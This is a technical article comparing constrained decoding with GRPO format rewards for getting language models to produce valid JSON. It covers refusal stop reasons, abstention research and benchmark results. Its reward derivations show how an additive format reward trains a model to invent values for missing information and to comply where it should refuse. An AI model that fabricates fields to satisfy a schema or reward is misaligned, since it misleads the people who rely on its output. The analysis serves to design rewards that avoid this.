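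Every successful response from Anthropic's API has a `stop_reason` field, which is `end_turn` when Claude finishes normally and `refusal` when it declines, according to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*. Because a refusal counts as a successful response, software that only checks for errors won't notice it. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* adds that customers pay for the tokens Claude writes before refusing. *Claude API Structured Output*, a third-party guide, warns that a refusal takes priority over the schema and that the response won't match it.

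Anthropic and OpenAI also report why an output is unfinished. Anthropic's `stop_reason` is `max_tokens` if the output reached the developer's limit and `model_context_window_exceeded` if it filled the context window, the maximum text the model can process at once. OpenAI's reference page *Cancel a response* lists a field for incomplete responses whose value is `max_output_tokens` or `content_filter`.

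If the shop's software doesn't check these fields, it may treat a refusal as a formatting error or report a truncated object as a fault in the schema.

These signals don't cover the other conflicts. The documentation describes the refusal exit as a safety measure, so a developer can't count on it when a call hasn't been transcribed. The service would report that Claude had finished normally even if every value in the ticket was false.

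### What each reward teaches

No published experiment appears to have trained a model with a format reward and then tested it on fields where no allowed value is correct. The calculations below therefore rely on the reward definitions and the GRPO formula, with invented numbers.

Suppose the shop trains on an untranscribed call, and its schema has no escape value. Three rollouts are valid objects with an invented sentiment. The fourth says in prose that there is no transcript. If the answer key marks no sentiment as right, the rewards are as follows:

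| Rollout | Additive reward | Advantage | Gated reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three valid inventions | 1 each | +0.58 each | 0 each | 0 |
| Honest reply in prose | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | 0 |

The additive reward trains the model to make up an answer. As with the sarcastic ticket, reducing the format reward to 0.1 doesn't change the advantages. The gated reward is zero for both kinds of reply, so training on this ticket doesn't change the model.

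The gated reward is neutral only if the answer key has no answer for the ticket. But an annotator who had to choose from the same three labels may have guessed "negative". If an invented label matches that guess with probability p, it gets an average reward of p, while the honest reply still gets zero.

Adding an escape value lets an honest reply be valid. The format reward is then the same for an escape value and an invention, so it can't favour either, and the outcome depends on the rest of the reward. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns w and the escape value earns a. If the model would answer correctly with probability p, a concrete answer earns p + (1 − p) × w on average. The escape value earns more when

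p < (a − w) ÷ (1 − w)

If wrong answers carry no penalty and the escape value earns no reward, a and w are both zero. The condition becomes p < 0, which is impossible, so a guess never does worse on average than "unknown". If a = 0 and w = −1, the escape value is better whenever p is below one half. A reward of 0.5 for the escape value and no penalty for errors gives the same threshold.

The shop could also include untranscribed calls in its training data and mark the escape value as the right answer for them. It would then need no separate reward for "unknown", but it would have to know which tickets lack the information. Some benchmarks already score blank fields this way. *ExtractBench* (2026), published in February, distinguishes inventing a value from leaving one out. In a July benchmark with the same name, *ExtractBench* (2026), a correct null counts as a right answer, and an invented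 value lowers both precision and recall. A reward based on such a score would give credit for correct nulls.

### Evidence from training models to say "unknown"

The closest experiments train models to abstain from answering questions in ordinary text. *TruthRL* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for expressing uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer. *TIAR* (2026) shows that this reward favors answering over abstaining when the probability of being right is above one half. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) points out that a reward based only on right and wrong answers can't teach a model when to abstain.

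With *TruthRL*'s reward, three wrong answers and one abstention receive rewards of −1, −1, −1 and 0, so the abstention has an advantage of +1.73. If one rollout is right and three abstain, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and each abstention has an advantage of −0.58. Consistent with this, abstention in *TruthRL*'s experiments became more common on questions where the model produced only wrong answers and abstentions, and less common where at least one answer was right.

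*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) uses a gated version of this reward, which also requires the right format. The reward is 1 for a valid right answer, a chosen amount for a valid abstention (the escape value), and −1 for everything else. An honest reply in the wrong format gets the same −1 as an invented answer, so the model has an incentive to express its uncertainty in the form that the software can read.

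Rewarding "unknown" can lead a model to stop answering hard questions. *KARL* (2026) describes this "abstention collapse" under fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1. On hard questions, many groups of rollouts contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and training on each of these groups makes abstaining more likely. Once every rollout in a group abstains, the rewards are equal, so the model can't learn from that question to answer again. *Abstention as an Action* (2026) derives a similar loss of learning signal and proposes a fix similar to scoring the confidence the model reports with its answer.

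Other researchers vary the reward for abstaining. *TIAR* sets it according to the model's success rate on each question, from 1 if every attempt fails to −1 if every attempt succeeds. *To Answer or to Abstain* measures the success rate before training and corrects the reward if the model abstains too much or too little. For the shop, either scheme would give a higher reward for "unknown" on an untranscribed call than on the blender ticket. Nobody has shown that these results carry over to schemas, where one object can contain three fields with good evidence and one with none.

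The same derivation applies to the remaining conflicts. Under an additive reward, a valid object gets credit even if the model skipped a necessary search, and a valid answer to a request that the model should refuse scores higher than the refusal. To avoid training against refusals, a developer has to exempt them from the format reward or reward them separately.

The table combines these derivations with the evidence on masks and two-pass generation. In the second and fifth columns, the schema has no escape value.

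| Conflict | Mask | Additive reward | Gated reward | Two-pass generation | What makes the right output possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The information is missing | Forces a filler or an invention | Favours an invention over an honest invalid reply | Pays for neither, unless a guess matches the key | Allows an honest draft, but not an honest label in the object | An escape value, with a reward for using it correctly |
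| The right answer is "none of these" | Forces a listed label or an extra entry | Favours a valid wrong answer over an honest invalid one | Pays for neither, unless a guess matches the key | Allows the right draft, but not the right object | A "none" or "mixed" value, and no minimum length |
| The schema forbids a necessary step | Blocks the step, whatever the model has learned | Pays for a valid object without the step | Pays for skipping the step only if the answer is right | Allows the step in the first call | Two passes, or a grammar that also accepts tool calls |
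| The model should refuse | Blocks the refusal unless the service provides an exit | Favours compliance | Pays nothing for the refusal | Allows a refusal in the first call | A separate refusal signal that the reward does not penalise |

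## How dependable and how costly each approach is

Adding an escape value or a "mixed" label to a schema helps only if the output follows the schema. Constrained decoding can guarantee this, but only for schemas the engine supports. Engines differ widely in how many schemas they support and how much they slow generation.

### How many schemas an engine can enforce

Geng and colleagues collected the 9,558 schemas in JSONSchemaBench from function calls, GitHub projects, the server software Kubernetes and other real systems. They recorded whether each engine accepted a schema and whether the output then passed a validator. The open-source engines all ran Llama 3.2 1B and produced one output per schema. These engines had 40 seconds to compile the grammar and another 40 to generate the output, and a timeout counted as a failure.

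In the table, the number before the slash is the percentage of schemas the engine accepted, and the number after it is the percentage for which the output was valid. The GitHub schemas have 10–30 fields (easy), 30–100 (medium) or 100–500 (hard).

| Engine | Function calls | GitHub easy | GitHub medium | GitHub hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (schema in prompt only) | – / 90 | – / 65 | – / 38 | – / 13 |
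| Guidance | 98 / 96 | 90 / 86 | 79 / 69 | 60 / 41 |
| llama.cpp | 98 / 95 | 85 / 75 | 77 / 57 | 61 / 39 |
| XGrammar | 100 / 93 | 91 / 79 | 79 / 52 | 69 / 28 |
| Outlines | 99 / 95 | 86 / 59 | 72 / 29 | 47 / 3 |
| OpenAI's service | 89 / 89 | 30 / 29 | 13 / 12 | 9 / 9 |

On all three GitHub sets, Outlines produced fewer valid objects than the same model without a mask, mainly because it ran out of time. It often took between 40 seconds and 10 minutes on lists with a minimum length and on fields with fixed options, and the shop's ticket schema has both.

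OpenAI's service ran a different model, so its results are not directly comparable with the others. It rejected 91% of the hard schemas but produced valid output for nearly all of those it accepted. Geng and colleagues infer that commercial providers implement only the parts of JSON Schema they can enforce reliably. The figures date from January 2025, and both the services and the open engines may support more now.

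An engine can accept a schema without enforcing all of it. To test this, Geng and colleagues used the official JSON Schema test suite, which pairs schemas with objects that a correct validator must accept or reject. An engine passed a test if it could generate every valid object and blocked every invalid one. XGrammar failed to compile at least one schema in only 3 of the suite's 45 categories, but it let invalid objects through in 38. Guidance had compile failures in 25 categories but let invalid objects through in only one. A developer who uses a permissive engine therefore still has to validate the output.

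Guidance, whose own project hosts the benchmark, did best on most of these measures. The test suite is independent, though, because the maintainers of JSON Schema wrote it for validators.

### When the provider rejects the schema

The February paper *ExtractBench* tested six commercial models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on extracting data from 35 long, realistic PDF documents, using five schemas with 12 to 369 fields. When the schema was in the prompt, 107 of the 210 outputs were valid, but the number fell to 77 with the providers' own schema enforcement switched on.

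Most of this drop came from rejected schemas. All three providers refused to compile the résumé schema, so the number of valid outputs for résumés fell from 26 of 42 to zero.

*ExtractBench* also suggests that following a grammar may leave a model with less capacity for reading the document, but its results give this little support. Outside the résumés, the published percentages imply 604 correct fields with the schema in the prompt and 608 with enforcement. Individual models changed much more than the total. GPT-5 fell from 86.9% to 70.0% on credit agreements but rose from zero to 32.3% on research papers. The paper reports an average of 14.7% for research papers with enforcement, but the six models' scores average 24.5%.

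No model produced valid output for the 369-field schema, which covers American companies' financial reports, with or without enforcement. A complete answer takes about 24,400 tokens. With the schema in the prompt, many outputs failed because of a stray comma before a closing bracket, which a mask should prevent, and many others were empty. *ExtractBench* suggests that the grammar may have exceeded the services' internal limits. A developer can split such a schema into smaller ones, although the paper did not test this.

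### Speed

Whether masks are slow, as supporters of rewards often object, depends on the engine. Geng and colleagues measured generation with Llama 3.1 8B on a single data-centre GPU. The table gives their median times for function-calling schemas, and the last column gives the time for a 100-token object, estimated from those medians.

| Engine | Compiling the schema (s) | Time to first token (s) | Each further token (ms) | 100-token object (s) |
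|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.10 | 15.4 | 1.6 |
| Guidance | 0.00 | 0.24 | 6.4 | 0.9 |
| llama.cpp | 0.05 | 0.20 | 30.0 | 3.2 |
| Outlines | 3.48 | 3.65 | 30.3 | 6.7 |

Guidance is faster than unmasked generation because it skips steps where the grammar leaves no choice. After the label "negative", for example, the ticket grammar allows only a closing quotation mark, a comma and the next field name, so Guidance can add them all at once instead of running the model for each token. Across five sets of schemas, this cut the time per token by 38% to 60%, which Geng and colleagues summarise as a speed-up of 50%. The saving should be smaller for objects that are mostly free text, such as a long list of complaints.

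XGrammar ran on different software, where it took 66.8 milliseconds per token on these schemas and Guidance took 36.9. Geng and colleagues did not report a time without masking for that software, so their results don't show how much XGrammar slowed the model. (Dong and colleagues, who built XGrammar, found almost no slowdown.) All the tests ran one request at a time, so they don't show how the engines perform on a busy server.

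### A reward with five parts

The claim that constrained decoding is slow is central to *RL-Struct*, published in December 2025, which trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO to write recipes as JSON. Its reward is a weighted sum:

reward = 1.0 × readable + 1.0 × fields + 0.5 × fence + 0.5 × content + 0.1 × length

- "Readable" is 1 if a JSON parser can read the output.
- "Fields" is 1 if every required field name is present.
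- "Fence" is 0.5 for a Markdown code block, plus 0.3 if the output contains the label "json".
- "Content" measures word overlap with a reference answer, from 0 to 1.
- "Length" is −0.1 if the output is too short or too long, and 0 otherwise.

This reward is additive, and correct content adds little to the total. A perfect recipe scores 2.9, and one with every field present but every value wrong scores 2.4. The reward also adds points for a code fence, which would break software that expects bare JSON, such as the shop's.

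The table compares the trained model with three alternatives based on Qwen3-4B. Direct preference optimization trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs, here valid and invalid ones. The content score combines word overlap with a rating from GPT-4.

| Method | Readable JSON (%) | Content score (%) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples | 72.1 | 80.0 | 90.8 |
| Direct preference optimization | 88.4 | 82.0 | 90.2 |
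| RL-Struct | 92.1 | 84.5 | 90.6 |
| Outlines mask | 100.0 | 79.5 | 15.2 |

Removing one reward at a time shows that each mostly improves what it measures. Without the reward for readable JSON, the share of readable outputs fell from 92.1% to 68.3%. Without the reward for required fields, structural accuracy fell from 89.7% to 45.6%, while readability hardly changed. The content score stayed between 83.0% and 85.0% in every version, but none removed the content reward. The paper also defines structural accuracy poorly. One version scored 85.2% on it although only 68.3% of its outputs were readable, so the measure must count some outputs that no program could use.

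*RL-Struct* reports similar results on two other tasks. For school mathematics in JSON, 88.9% of outputs were readable, compared with 65.8% for fine-tuning. For calling software tools, the shares were 94.5% and 78.5%. The paper presents these results as transfer to unseen schemas, but it doesn't make clear whether the model had trained on these tasks. It also lists as a limitation that the model may need retraining for entirely new schemas, whereas Outlines adapts to them immediately.

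In *RL-Struct*'s speed comparison, the trained model was six times as fast as the masked one. Geng and colleagues also found Outlines slow. It took two to three times as long per token as the unmasked model, or about four times as long for a 100-token object if it had to compile the schema first. But Guidance was faster than the unmasked model in the same tests. The sixfold gap comes from one engine in one setup, so it isn't evidence that constrained decoding is slow in general.

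Retrying the unreadable outputs makes little difference to this comparison, because it lowers the trained model's effective speed only from 90.6 to about 83 tokens per second.

### Training a very small model for 100 steps

Training with a format reward can be cheap. *Fine-tuning a 350M Model for Better Structured Outputs in 100 GRPO Steps*, a Hugging Face blog post by Monigatti, burtenshaw and Paniego, describes a run on a free GPU with about 500 examples. They trained LFM2.5-350M, a model with 350 million parameters, by adjusting about 6 million added weights. They rewarded the model for valid formatting, the right number of fields and conformity to the schema.

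They tested it with *IFStruct*, a benchmark from Liquid AI, which also developed the model. Each prompt asks for a few invented items, such as recipes or invoices, in JSON or YAML (another data format). The content isn't scored, but an output passes only if it meets every structural requirement, including the number of items and any ban on code fences or commentary.

The model passed 22.6% of the tests before the 100 steps and 29.7% afterwards. Its pass rate for JSON rose from 18.0% to 31.9%, while its rate for YAML changed little. Liquid AI's own GRPO run raised the model's score from 21.1% to 44.9%. That is higher than the 36.3% scored by the much larger Qwen3.5-4B, but more than half the outputs still failed. Gemma 4 31B scored 95.9% without this training.

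Liquid AI's run also raised the model's score on a separate extraction benchmark from 56.1 to 68.0, which suggests that some of the learning carried over to other schemas. On StructEval, which tests several notations, its score rose by only about two points.

Neither run included a test with a mask. The model can be used with one, since vLLM's *LFM2.5 350M* page explains how to enforce a JSON schema without any training. The page warns that the enforced schema isn't shown to the model, so the developer has to explain in the prompt what the fields mean. In IFStruct, many requests describe the structure only in conversational prose, sometimes with requirements that change partway through. Someone would have to turn such a request into a schema before an engine could enforce it.

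### No test on equal terms

A fair comparison would test one model with and without reward training, and with and without a mask, on schemas it had not trained on. No published study appears to have done this for a broad set of schemas. *RL-Struct* did not combine its trained model with a mask. It also lacks a clear baseline for the untrained model without a mask, because the "zero-shot" scores it gives for recipes come from GPT-3.5. Rombach and colleagues varied both the reward and the grammar, but only for one kind of diagram.

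Even results on the same benchmark don't show which approach is more dependable. In a size-weighted average over the eight groups of schemas that Geng and colleagues tested, Guidance raised a small Llama model's share of valid outputs from about 52% to 75%. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano scored 86.9% after its reward training, but it already scored higher than Llama with Guidance before that training, so its higher score is weak evidence of which method works better. Nobody has published Nemotron's score with Guidance, or the Llama model's score after the same reward training.

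### Valid objects with wrong values

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) tested 21 models on extracting data from encyclopedia passages, scanned documents and meeting recordings. The models received all the material as text, so the test didn't measure how well they read images or understood speech. The prompt included the schema, but nothing forced the output to follow it.

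Every model produced valid objects at least 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right overall. The best value accuracy was 83.0% on the encyclopedia passages, 67.2% on the scanned documents and 23.7% on the meetings. On the passages, GPT-5.4's output was nearly always valid, but fewer than half of its objects were correct in every field. In one meeting transcript, a product's target age was 15 to 35 years, but a model wrote "25 to 35".

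The scoring is strict. "United States" counts as wrong where the answer key has "American", and a list with the correct entries in the wrong order also scores zero. With partial credit for overlapping words, the best model on the meetings scored 46.4% instead of 23.7%. Part of the gap between validity and accuracy therefore comes from the strict scoring.

Singh and colleagues also tested three models on the 115 meeting records with the providers' enforcement switched on. The last column shows accuracy within valid objects, before and after enforcement. This is value accuracy divided by the share of valid objects, since an invalid object scores zero for its values.

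| Model | Valid objects (%) | Values right (%) | Values right within valid objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 → 95.6 | 23.7 → 27.0 | 27.6 → 28.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3 → 86.9 | 19.0 → 21.2 | 24.6 → 24.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9 → 80.8 | 18.0 → 17.3 | 20.7 → 21.4 |

Enforcement barely changed the accuracy within valid objects. The small gains for the two Gemini models came almost entirely from having more valid objects to score. Even with enforcement, 4% to 19% of outputs were invalid. The benchmark's limit of 2,048 output tokens may have cut some of them off. The test covered only 115 records and three models, so effects could be larger elsewhere.

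### Who bears which cost

| | Constrained decoding | Format reward |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The decoder, with the probability of every token | The model's weights |
| Work in advance | Compiling each schema, in anything from milliseconds to minutes | A training run, usually lasting hours |
| Work per output | From less than half to about three times the unmasked time per token | No extra time per token, but some retries |
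| New schema | Compile again | Perhaps train again |
| New model | Compile again for its vocabulary | Train again |
| Remaining invalid outputs | Unfinished outputs and rules the engine doesn't enforce | Possible with any schema |

A developer who runs an open model can choose either method and pays the full cost. With a commercial service, the provider controls both the weights and the decoder. The provider compiles the schema, and the customer notices only a delay on the first request with a new schema, according to the OpenAI documentation that *ExtractBench* quotes. The customer must also accept the provider's limits on schemas.

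Whether training saves computing time depends on the engine it replaces. The training run in *RL-Struct* took about 11 hours on one consumer GPU. At the speeds Geng and colleagues measured, an unmasked model takes about 1.5 seconds less than Outlines on a 100-token ticket once the schema has been compiled, so the shop would have to process about 27,000 tickets to recover the 11 hours. It would never recover them compared with Guidance, which is faster than unmasked generation. These figures are rough because they come from different GPUs, and they leave out the labour of writing a reward and collecting examples.

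Microsoft's *When Does RL Actually Help Fine-Tuning?* compared tasks of different difficulty and found that room for improvement alone was not enough to make reinforcement learning worthwhile after fine-tuning.

The strongest reason to train the model is to meet a requirement that a grammar can't express, such as that each citation must support the sentence before it. Some requirements that a grammar made from the schema can't enforce can still be met without training, by building a grammar for each input. For example, the shop wants each quotation to occur word for word in the ticket. It could build a grammar for each ticket that allows only passages from that ticket, as Geng, Josifoski and colleagues did for sentence trees. Compiling each grammar would take almost no time with Guidance and several seconds with Outlines.
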